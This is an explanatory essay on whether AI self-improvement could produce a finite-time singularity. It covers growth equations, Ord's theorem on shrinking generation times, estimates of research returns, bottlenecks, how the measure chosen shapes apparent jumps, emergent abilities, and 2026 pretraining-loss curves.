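dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

If C is held constant, this is the growth equation that von Foerster and Roodman fitted to history, with r = 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, A becomes infinite at a finite date.

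Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, so r is 1.2. Doubling efficiency doubles the labour, which raises the growth rate by 52%, but ideas also become harder to find, which then cuts the rate by 24%. The growth rate ends up 15% higher, and the next doubling takes 87% as long. If the first doubling takes a year, infinitely many doublings take 7.7 years in total. If β is 0.7 instead, each doubling takes 7% longer than the one before, and efficiency never becomes infinite at a finite date.

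Ord points out that this is a model of a "labour explosion", since the AI researchers become more numerous but not more intelligent. He thinks it may be a lower bound, because they could also work on increasing their own intelligence.

### Estimates close to the threshold

If AI does all the research, whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio λ/β, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if the ratio is above 1. Researchers estimate it by comparing how fast software improved in the past with how fast the research effort behind it grew. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) adds a new estimate to several published ones.

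| Software | Central estimate of λ/β | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running language models, Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson put the ratio between 1 and 4. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill used such evidence to give about even odds that AI-driven software progress would keep accelerating by itself. They raised the odds to about 75% if AI also designs better chips, and to about 90% if robots build and run the chip factories too. These estimates leave out human obstacles such as regulation and conflict, and they are for acceleration, which need not lead to infinity.

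Small errors in the ratio have large consequences. If β is 0.5 and the ratio is 1.07, each doubling takes 97.6% as long as the last, so if the first takes one year, growth reaches infinity in about 42 years. If the ratio is 0.97, growth never reaches infinity. Only one range in the table, Ho and Whitfill's for language models, is entirely above 1. The other four include both 0.97 and 1.07, so they are consistent with either outcome.

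Tadepalli also doubts that a single quantity can describe AI research. In Jones's equation, enough poor researchers can replace any good one. This implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of computing power has to be divided among more and more tasks.

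An explosion therefore requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. On Tadepalli's central estimates, capability is well above the threshold of 1, at 3.45, and efficiency is just above it, at 1.07. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are noisy and come from the past.

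A more direct approach is to measure how much each new model speeds up the work on the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests. They calculate that acceleration would sustain itself if a model one point higher on the index made research at least 15% more productive.

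Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than the model the AI company released in February 2025. Its engineers have estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely too high, but even a fourfold gain over 16 points comes to only 9% per point, compounded. They conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough, though it is getting stronger. OpenAI, for example, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

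*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds an economic loop, in which higher output funds more research. In the paper's simple simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and a finite-time singularity follows within six years.

### Improvement in rounds

These equations describe smooth growth, in which every gain in efficiency speeds up research at once. In practice, an AI system cannot help build its successor until its own training is finished. Ord compares this with the howl of feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to cross the gap, so the volume rises in steps of that length. A smooth equation describes such short steps well, but rounds of AI improvement can take months or years.

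If A grows smoothly according to dA/dt = A², starting from A = 1, it reaches infinity at t = 1. Suppose instead that improvement comes in rounds, and each round adds A² times the length of the round, where A is the value at the start of that round.

| t | Smooth growth | Rounds of length 0.1 | Rounds of length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 1 | infinite | 6.1 | 2 |
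| 1.5 | none | 16,250 | 2 |
| 2 | none | a number with 104 digits | 6 |

If every round takes the same amount of time, A is finite at every date, however large the gains, because only finitely many rounds can finish by then and each adds a finite amount. For A to become infinite in a finite time, infinitely many rounds would have to finish in that time, so the rounds would have to get shorter.

Ord calls the time that one round takes its generation time, by analogy with generations of people or of neutrons in a chain reaction. His Singularity Theorem states that capability becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

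1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. Capability passes every finite level if the rounds continue for ever.

If the generation times add up to a finite total and capability has no ceiling, infinitely many rounds finish by the date when that total has elapsed, and capability passes every level before then. Both conditions are necessary. If the times have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit in before any date, so capability is still finite then. If capability has a ceiling, even infinitely many rounds cannot take it to infinity.

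Shrinking generation times do not always have a finite total. Suppose the generations last 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The third and fourth together last more than half a unit, as do the next four, the eight after those, and so on, so the total eventually exceeds any number. If the generations last 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the total is only about 1.64.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave the classic example of a finite total in 1985. Suppose that engineers double the speed of computers every two years, and that AI running on those computers then takes over their work. Once computers are twice as fast, the AI thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. Later doublings take half a year, a quarter of a year and so on, and after 2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years the computers would be infinitely fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec later worked out that speed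 need not grow exponentially with each generation of machines. Growth with the square of the number of generations would be enough, though linear growth would be too slow.

The theorem's most surprising consequence is how little the size of the gains matters. Ord imagines a system that multiplies its capability A by 2^A in every round, with rounds lasting 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Starting from 1, A grows to 2, 8 and 2,048. After the fourth round, at t = 2.08, it has 620 digits. But A never becomes infinite, because the total length of the rounds grows without limit.

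He contrasts this with a system that adds only 1/n to its capability in round n. Its rounds shrink very slightly faster, lasting 1/n^1.01 instead of 1/n. At t = 64 it has gained only about 100. But the lengths of all its rounds add up to 100.6, while its shrinking gains add up without limit. Its capability therefore becomes infinite at t = 100.6, when that of the system with the enormous gains is still finite.

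Generation time is also different from doubling time, the measure usually given in statistics on AI progress. If a system's capability starts at 2 and is squared once a year, it reaches 4, 16 and then 256 in the first three years. In the tenth year it doubles the equivalent of 512 times, an average of more than once a day. But the whole increase comes at once at the end of the year, and capability is finite at every date.

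### The shortest possible round

Growth can therefore reach infinity by a particular date only if generation times shrink towards zero. In Solomonoff's example, the twentieth doubling would take two minutes and the thirtieth about a tenth of a second. Within each of those times, people or machines would have to design, manufacture and install faster chips.

Real rounds of improvement take far longer. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill reported in 2025 that training a leading AI model took about three months. Putting new chip technology into factories and producing a stock of chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. AI might shorten all of these times. Some improvements, such as adjusting a model after its main training, take much less time. A system can redesign the software tools around it within seconds, but Ord expects such improvements to run out quickly if the model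 stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that people or machines could bring the generation times that matter arbitrarily close to zero.

Suppose that no doubling in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 years, after which computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. From then on, their speed doubles every month, so it never becomes infinite but still grows very quickly. At the end of the fourth year, when it would have become infinite without this limit, it is 64 times the original speed. A year later it is 262,144 times the original.

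Ord concludes that growth faster than any exponential but without a singularity is "the default" once a model includes rounds. Such growth requires only that the gain per round increase more than in proportion to capability, while a singularity requires the length of each round to shrink to zero. He considers it plausible that capability would first rise exponentially at the pace of human research, then faster than exponentially as AI shortened the rounds. Once the rounds could get no shorter, capability would rise exponentially again, much faster than before, and finally level off.

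His argument that growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date seems sound, since it requires only that each round take some minimum time. Because any minimum is enough, the argument implies little about how steep the growth would be. A minimum of a millionth of a second would also rule out infinity, but people living through the growth would not notice the difference. The smooth models can still describe the steep part well. In the table, growth in rounds of 0.1 stays close to the smooth curve at first and shoots up only a little later.

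The growth also has to end. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill estimate that better software alone could make computing power about 10¹³ times as effective, or about 43 doublings, before it reached physical limits. If each round of improvement took three months, reaching those limits would take about 11 years if every round doubled effectiveness, and a little over three years if every round multiplied it by ten.

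In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) propose that AI companies use their own records to estimate how strongly the speed of improvement responds to capability. This estimate gives the exponent r in the standard equation, and a value above 1 would be a warning. Like the historical growth data, though, such a measurement could not by itself show that capability would become infinite. Jafari and colleagues also suggest calculating the fastest improvement that a data centre's power supply and data connections permit. This looks more promising, because a firm enough limit on the speed of improvement rules out infinity whatever happens at higher levels of capability.

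### Easy improvements first

Robin Hanson objected in 1998 that people tend to make the easiest improvements first. Schools teach the most valuable concepts early, and later years add less. Factory workers get faster with practice, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Average scores on intelligence tests rose for a century without accelerating. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades, yet Moore's law did not speed up, because the engineers' tasks also got harder.

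In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives the difficulty of finding new ideas as one of his main reasons for doubting an intelligence explosion. The best-known evidence of this difficulty comes from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and other economists, which found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

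Diminishing returns are real, and the models already include them as β. The outcome depends on whether they outweigh the growth in labour. Hardly any labour was added in Hanson's examples, since a student who learns more is still one student. But AI software that becomes twice as efficient can do the work of twice as many researchers on the same computers.

The figure of 18 also makes the history of chips look more discouraging than it is. According to Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, each doubling of the resources for hardware research led to about five doublings in the computing power a dollar could buy. The ratio would be lower if it counted only intellectual work, and it should fall as chips approach physical limits. But if chips could have supplied all the research labour for their successors, a ratio near five would have been more than enough for acceleration.

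Hanson's point about engineers is harder to answer. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the same example of an earlier feedback loop, in which better chips led to better tools for designing chips. That loop did not run away, probably because people still had to do much of the work. Tadepalli's condition on capability covers this case, because tools that make engineers more productive are not enough for runaway growth until AI can take over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

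### Experiments, computers and institutions

Research also needs things that clever software cannot supply by itself. AI companies use most of their research computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues list computing power for experiments as a possible bottleneck, along with computing power for training, good data and the human judgement that AI may lack.

In one model by Cunningham and colleagues, a task has two steps whose costs add up. If each step costs one dollar and AI makes one of them a million times cheaper, the total falls from two dollars to just over one. Further progress on that step would save almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt because growth accelerates for a while, but the acceleration stops unless AI can also improve the other step.

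Better methods may also need bigger computers before they are of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability equals computing power, T, multiplied by the smaller of T and the quality of the software, A. If T stays fixed, capability can never exceed T², however good the software becomes.

The usual reply is that the bottlenecks will ease. More capable AI brings in money to buy more computers and data, and AI may learn to do the tasks that limit its progress. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth in their model if automation spreads to new tasks fast enough. But new computers have to be manufactured, so each round of improvement takes much longer when it depends on them than when it needs only software. If bottlenecks ease in this way, a long acceleration becomes more likely, and infinite growth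 by a particular date becomes less likely.

The philosopher Max More applied the same kind of objection to society as a whole in 1998. He argued that a superintelligence, however fast it could think, would still have to wait for experiments, raise money and get people and companies to cooperate. Businesses had used computers for decades before the benefits showed up in their productivity. He accepted that change would speed up, but predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity". Recent events offer some support for his view. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

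More's argument fits well with Ord's later theorem. If every round of improvement needs financing, construction and planning permission, the slowest of these sets a minimum generation time. The argument is weaker for research done entirely on one company's computers, where a round may need no outside permission.

A surge could also be very fast. Ord considers the case in which AI makes research ten times as fast and the growth curve keeps its old shape. Each year would then bring ten years of progress, though nothing would become infinite and growth need not even be faster than exponential.

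### Explosions in the economy

The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017). In Type I, the growth rate rises without limit, but output is finite at every date. In Type II, output becomes infinite at a finite date.

Type I can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods, including more machines, while technology improves at a steady rate. Better technology lets the machines multiply faster, so the growth rate keeps rising, but output never becomes infinite. Type II can happen if machines also do all the research, so that faster growth also speeds up technological improvement. Ord's argument about rounds applies here too, because factories and laboratories need time to turn one year's output into the next year's machines. That delay would make Type II more like Type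 I.

Automating research may not be the most important step for the economy. Trammell and Korinek review economic models and conclude that fully automating production, so that machines can make copies of themselves, would by itself raise growth dramatically. Automating research would speed up this change but might not cause it alone.

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which first appeared in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in economic statistics. In his model, whether an explosion occurs depends mainly on how easily computers and software can replace other inputs, especially labour. If they can do so easily enough, cheaper computing should speed up productivity growth and give the owners of capital a growing share of income. Capital's share had risen, but productivity growth had slowed, and Nordhaus concluded from his tests as a whole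 that a singularity was not near.

His data predate ChatGPT, but so far the newer evidence doesn't show an explosion of either type, either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 business executives, in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

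But economic statistics could miss an acceleration inside the AI companies. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help AI improve its own software from the broad capabilities the rest of the economy needs. AI might get better at tasks with quick, automatic checks, such as making a program run faster, long before it gets much better at running a hospital or a building site. The period of rapid improvement could then begin, and perhaps end, while productivity figures still looked ordinary.

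## What counts as a jump, and how the answer depends on the measure

The same AI progress can look like a jump on one graph and a gentle slope on another. People also use "sharp discontinuity" for three different shapes of curve.

When a railway raises a fare from €20 to €25, the ticket price jumps, because it changes without ever being €22. Mathematicians would call the price discontinuous. When a driver leaves a village for the motorway, the distance covered starts to grow faster, but the car doesn't skip any kilometres. Its graph has a sharp corner at that point but no discontinuity. A hyperbolic curve has no jump and no corner before its final date T, where its slope becomes infinite. The textbook term for the break at T is "infinite discontinuity".

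Progress can be very fast without being discontinuous. A quantity that doubles every week has no jump, corner or vertical stretch. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who expects "merely very powerful" AI to arrive before "incredibly powerful" AI. His example is AI that produces 50% economic growth arriving some years before AI that produces 100%. Such progress would be continuous but still much faster than anything economists have recorded.

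The strict definition is also of little use for technology. When a company releases a better model, the best score on a test goes up that day without passing through the values in between. Every improvement counts as a jump under this definition, so what matters is how large it is compared with earlier progress.

### Progress that arrives years early

*Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), by the research group AI Impacts, defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what the earlier trend would have predicted, and measures its size by how many years early the progress came. Suppose a measure had been rising by 2 units a year and last stood at 600. Five years later, an invention takes it to 800. At the old rate, those 200 units would have taken 100 years instead of five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

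AI Impacts looked at 38 trends in 21 areas, from bridges to particle accelerators, and found 88 discontinuities, each equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Of these, 39 were equal to more than a century. But many of the earlier trends were too short or irregular to show clearly what should have come next. Only 20 of the 88 departed clearly from a well-formed trend, and only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both clear and larger than a century. AI Impacts had picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so jumps are probably rarer in technology as a whole.

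An invention can be a jump on one measure but not on another. Nuclear weapons put the energy released per kilogram of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend, but they did not clearly improve the energy released per dollar.

Jumps and changes of slope also don't always occur together. In 1987 a new material raised the record temperature for superconductivity, in which a material carries current without resistance, by as much as 140 years of progress at the earlier rate. The record also started to climb faster, by 5.7 degrees a year instead of 0.41. Land speed records changed slope with hardly any jump. Measured against a single straight trend, no record came more than ten years early, but soon after the first jet-propelled car the records were rising by 164 miles per hour a year instead of 1.8.

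The size of a jump in years still depends on the choice of scale, because the scale affects how the old trend is extended. In the worked example, a given extension reaches 800 on the same date whatever units are on the axis, but an extension that is straight on an ordinary axis is curved on a logarithmic one. If the measure had been growing by a third of one percent a year, which is also 2 units at first, it would have reached 800 after 86 years instead of 100, and the discontinuity would shrink from 95 years to 81.

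The difference can be much larger with real data. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's biggest warships has eleven discontinuities of more than ten years between 1637 and 1876 if the trend is linear or exponential, but none if it is hyperbolic, the kind of trend that leads to a finite-time singularity. The *Great Eastern*, an enormous civilian steamship, was about 400 years early on an exponential trend, but 11 or 13 years early on a hyperbolic one.

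The definition also fails for anything that starts at zero. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts notes that the number of scooters of a given brand goes from zero to one on the first day of production, which is infinitely many years of progress at the old rate. The number of superintelligences would also go from zero to one on the day somebody built the first, however gradually AI had improved until then.

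### A straight line, an exponential or a slowdown

Intelligence has no agreed scale, and Ord distinguishes two reasons. First, people disagree about what to measure. Most AI tests count how many tasks a system can do, but the AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system learns. A model that needed a thousand times more data than another to learn the same skills would do equally well on such tests but much worse by Chollet's definition. Second, even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems, the ranking wouldn't show whether the gap between two systems is large or small.

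Chess is a simple example of the difficulty, because everyone agrees on what winning is. A player's Elo rating is a logarithm of a more basic quantity, strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. The table shows an imaginary program that gains 50 points a year on a fixed opponent and never draws.

| Year | Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Games won |
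|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 8 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 16 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 24 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

Over the same games, the program's progress is linear when measured in Elo points, exponential when measured in odds, and slowing when measured by games won. Ord complains that papers contrast the "linear" progress of chess programs with exponential progress elsewhere, although the difference may come entirely from the use of Elo.

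A nonlinear scale can even make steady progress appear to accelerate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long people need for the software tasks that the model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that this had been doubling about every seven months, but every three and a half months among recent models, which appears as a steeper slope on a logarithmic axis.

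Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Outside that range, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A line of models that improved at a constant rate would pass quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range, so the growth of its time horizon would seem to speed up and then slow down. Equal steps on METR's graph therefore don't represent equal increases in difficulty, though this does not show that the acceleration METR reports is an illusion.

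### What every change of scale preserves

Some features of growth don't depend on the scale. Suppose a system solves A problems an hour, and A = 1/(10 − t), where t is in years. It starts at a tenth of a problem an hour, reaches ten an hour after 9.9 years, and becomes infinitely fast in year 10. The time per problem, 1/A, is 10 − t hours, so it falls by one hour a year, from ten to zero. The slope is never infinite on this scale, but the date is still year 10, because taking zero hours per problem is the same as being infinitely fast.

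If A instead doubled every year, the hours per problem would halve every year and never reach zero. Switching to another scale that keeps the order of the values therefore doesn't change whether a quantity reaches the top of its scale in a finite time. It also doesn't change how the systems rank or the date on which an AI overtakes the best human. Whether growth is "linear", "exponential" or "super-exponential" does depend on the scale.

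A true jump remains a jump under any continuous change of scale, because no such change can fill in the missing values, though the jump may look larger or smaller. A corner remains a corner under any smooth change of scale that doesn't flatten the curve at that point. The change multiplies the slopes just before and just after the corner by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. But the ratio of average speeds over two long periods can change, because the scale may stretch by different amounts over the values the curve covers in each period.

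In the example above, no machine can reach the top of either scale, because it would have to solve problems in zero time. On other scales, reaching the top can be possible and even ordinary. Suppose engineers measure how many tasks a system completes between failures. If this number goes to infinity, the system's reliability has only reached 100%, as a calculator's does at adding small numbers. Ord compares this with a coordinate singularity. He points out that METR's time horizon behaves in much the same way, so an infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability at a certain kind of task, not unlimited intelligence.

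Physicists can check whether an infinity is real by calculating a curvature invariant from the metric. Nobody has anything like a metric for intelligence, so there may be no fact about whether AI's intelligence is growing exponentially, as there is about whether curvature is infinite at r = R.

### Chalmers and the capacity that has to grow

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers tried to state the case for an intelligence explosion without a general measure of intelligence. His argument requires a capacity, G, that amplifies itself, so that a system with more G is at least proportionately better at building systems that have it. People must also be able to build a system with more G than their own. Finally, some ability H that people care about, such as skill at science, must rise when G rises far enough.

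This is a useful guide to what researchers should measure. G might be skill at AI research, whether or not that counts as "intelligence", and researchers can then look for evidence of how it is linked to H. If G is instead effective computing power, Ord's doubts apply, because even an unlimited amount might not make today's kind of AI good at work whose quality no program can check. G could then explode while H levelled off.

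But whether G grows "proportionately" again depends on the choice of scale. If each generation has 10% more G than the last, the logarithm of G rises by the same amount each time, which is a shrinking percentage of the logarithm. The same growth is therefore proportionate when measured by G but not when measured by its logarithm, although both increase without limit.

Chalmers's target raises the same problem. He defines the most advanced stage, AI++, as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Suppose a mouse scores 1 on some test and the human scores 100. AI++ then begins at 199 if distance is the difference between scores, or at 10,000 if it is their ratio. Knowing only the order of intelligence doesn't determine which to use. The case for an explosion is stronger if it concludes that AI will be able to do something specific, such as run a laboratory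 without human help, because that either happens by a given date or doesn't.

### Counting rounds instead of years

Changing how we measure time can remove a date at which capability becomes infinite, but changing the scale of capability cannot. In Solomonoff's example, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4. If we count time in doublings instead of years, speed never becomes infinite, because after n doublings it is 2ⁿ times the original, which is finite for every n.

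The two counts correspond to two groups of observers whom the AI theorist Marcus Hutter compares in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012). AI researchers who run on the computers think faster as the computers speed up, so they experience every doubling as taking two years. They would notice nothing unusual in their work, although the world outside would seem to slow down almost to a standstill. People outside would see progress become too fast for them to follow. They might not even recognise it as progress, because efficiently compressed messages look like random noise to anyone who can't decode them.

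In Solomonoff's example, the insiders have unlimited time by their own count, while the outsiders wait four years. At a black hole, the roles are reversed. The person who falls in has a finite time left by her own watch, while her distant colleague could wait forever for the flash from the horizon without seeing it.

The insiders never run out of experienced time and the outsiders' calendar continues into year 5, so neither group is on a path that ends, whereas a singular spacetime has at least one path that does. The calendar is the relevant clock for people who have to decide when to act, but progress per round may be more informative for someone asking whether AI research is getting easier.

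Hutter's own theory gives another reason to be careful about infinity. It defines a best possible agent, so intelligence has a maximum, just as speed is limited by the speed of light. On this scale, an intelligence explosion cannot exceed a finite value. But the scale could legitimately be changed to make that maximum infinite, so the existence of a best possible agent matters more than whether its score is finite.

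### Abilities that seemed to appear from nowhere

The choice of measure became a practical dispute with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. On tasks such as arithmetic, small models scored near zero or near chance, and scores rose sharply above a certain size. If abilities appeared this way, nobody could predict them from smaller models.

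Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the suddenness often came from the scoring. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model gets each symbol right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 50% to 90% in steps of 10 percentage points, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 2.8%, 11% and 35%. On a graph, the ability seems to appear suddenly at around p = 80%, although the model's accuracy per symbol rises by the same amount at each step.

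"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability result from the choice of score. In models from the GPT-3 family, giving partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic turned a sudden rise into a gradual one. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, one that requires an exact match and one for multiple-choice questions. The paper also made image-recognition networks seem to acquire abilities suddenly by using a harsh enough score.

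The paper won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, replied that the harsh score is often the one that matters, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. This seems right, and it is compatible with the criticism that a model can be improving before its score jumps. A bank that wants to automate its payments will see an abrupt change in what it can use, while a researcher who tracks p will have seen the improvement that led up to it.

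*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues, 2024) found that on some tasks, models guessed at random until their pretraining loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell below a threshold, and then improved, even when scored on a continuous scale. So the scoring does not explain every ability that appears late, though the threshold was in loss rather than model size, and it marked the start of improvement rather than a leap. A steady fall in loss can therefore bring new abilities at particular moments, so a change in how fast it falls is worth watching.

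### OpenAI's loss curve

Such a change seems to have happened in 2026. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of its models' pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argues that most AI methods merely harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict a huge body of data, so AI companies should track how well their models predict.

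Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated. The model reads a text and, at each point, gives a probability for the word or fragment that actually comes next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give zero. OpenAI tested its models on part of its own code that it had kept out of training.

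*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis from METR, fits two joined straight lines to the 13 models. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. This factor depends on the method, and METR puts it between four and ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

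By AI Impacts' standard, this is a change of slope, not a jump. The steeper line falls by 0.117 in the nine months from February to November 2026, a drop that would have taken about 5.3 years at the old rate. The progress therefore came about four and a half years early, well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a jump, and it was spread across several models. Even a tenfold acceleration would have produced only 7.5 years of progress in nine months.

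The acceleration also changes little if progress is measured by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. The later fall is still about six and a half times as fast as the earlier one, because the whole change in loss is small. Measuring the share of avoidable loss removed could make recent progress look faster still. No model can predict text perfectly, so the loss has a floor somewhere above zero, and only the loss above that floor is avoidable. A fall from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove half of the avoidable loss if the floor were 0.7, but only about a ninth if it were close to zero.

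It is less certain that the new slope will last. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and then dropped a long way by GPT-6.2. A commenter on LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suspects that the drop reflects a backlog of research. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, OpenAI is catching up over a few releases, and the loss should decline more slowly once it has used up the backlog. If AI has instead permanently sped up the research, the loss should keep declining at the new rate. There have been too few models since February to tell which explanation is right.

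The curve may also be partly an artefact. thezvi reports that Toby Ord raised this worry and doubts it himself, but notes that OpenAI's test data were limited. OpenAI also changed how its models divide text into fragments between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could affect comparisons across that change.

### Measures that disagree about the date

Anthropic published its own loss curve in reply. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from rewards to give better answers. The figures below compare loss with Anthropic's index of capability and come from oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article.

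| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also scores lower on the capability index. Loss and the index therefore measure different things, because changing the scale of a measure would not change which model ranks higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's lead over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

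The measures also differ on when progress sped up. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a sharp bend in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. METR researchers suggest that models differ in how well they use long answers to reason step by step. Getting better at this can raise test scores while hardly changing the loss. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's.

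The capability indices also change slope abruptly, but at other times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of brief posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist finds that the best scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason. Anthropic's models began a similar speed-up only in late 2025. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar estimate from METR, which thinks that AI assistance probably drove much of the gain but has no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic got the benefits of large-scale reasoning training a year later than OpenAI. If so, the two changes are the same speed-up at two companies, and the best score in the industry is not rising four times as fast as it did before 2024.

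Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adds a measure with no corner. A single straight line best fits results on WeirdML, a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not concentrated on working under such tight limits. Depending on the measure and the company, AI progress changed speed in 2024, in late 2025, in February 2026 or never. A smooth change of scale cannot move a corner to another date, so these measures must be tracking different kinds of progress.

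## The argument that a world with superintelligence cannot be understood in advance

Vinge thought that nobody could know what superhuman minds would do with their abilities before such minds existed. Bostrom named this claim Unpredictability. Even a perfect measure of AI progress would not answer the question, because it would show only how capable AI was becoming.

Vinge met the problem while writing fiction. One of his first stories, "Bookworm, Run!", is about a chimpanzee with an amplified mind, and the obvious sequel was a story about the first amplified human. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, reprints his account of trying to write something similar. The editor John Campbell rejected it with the words "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." An author has to work out what each character would do next. Vinge could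 not do that for someone far more intelligent than himself, and he concluded that anyone who forecasts a future with such minds has the same problem.

He never numbered the steps, but his argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Minds more intelligent than people will exist.
2. Those minds will decide what happens.
3. To predict what happens, people would therefore have to predict what those minds do.
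4. Only a mind at least as intelligent can predict what another mind does.

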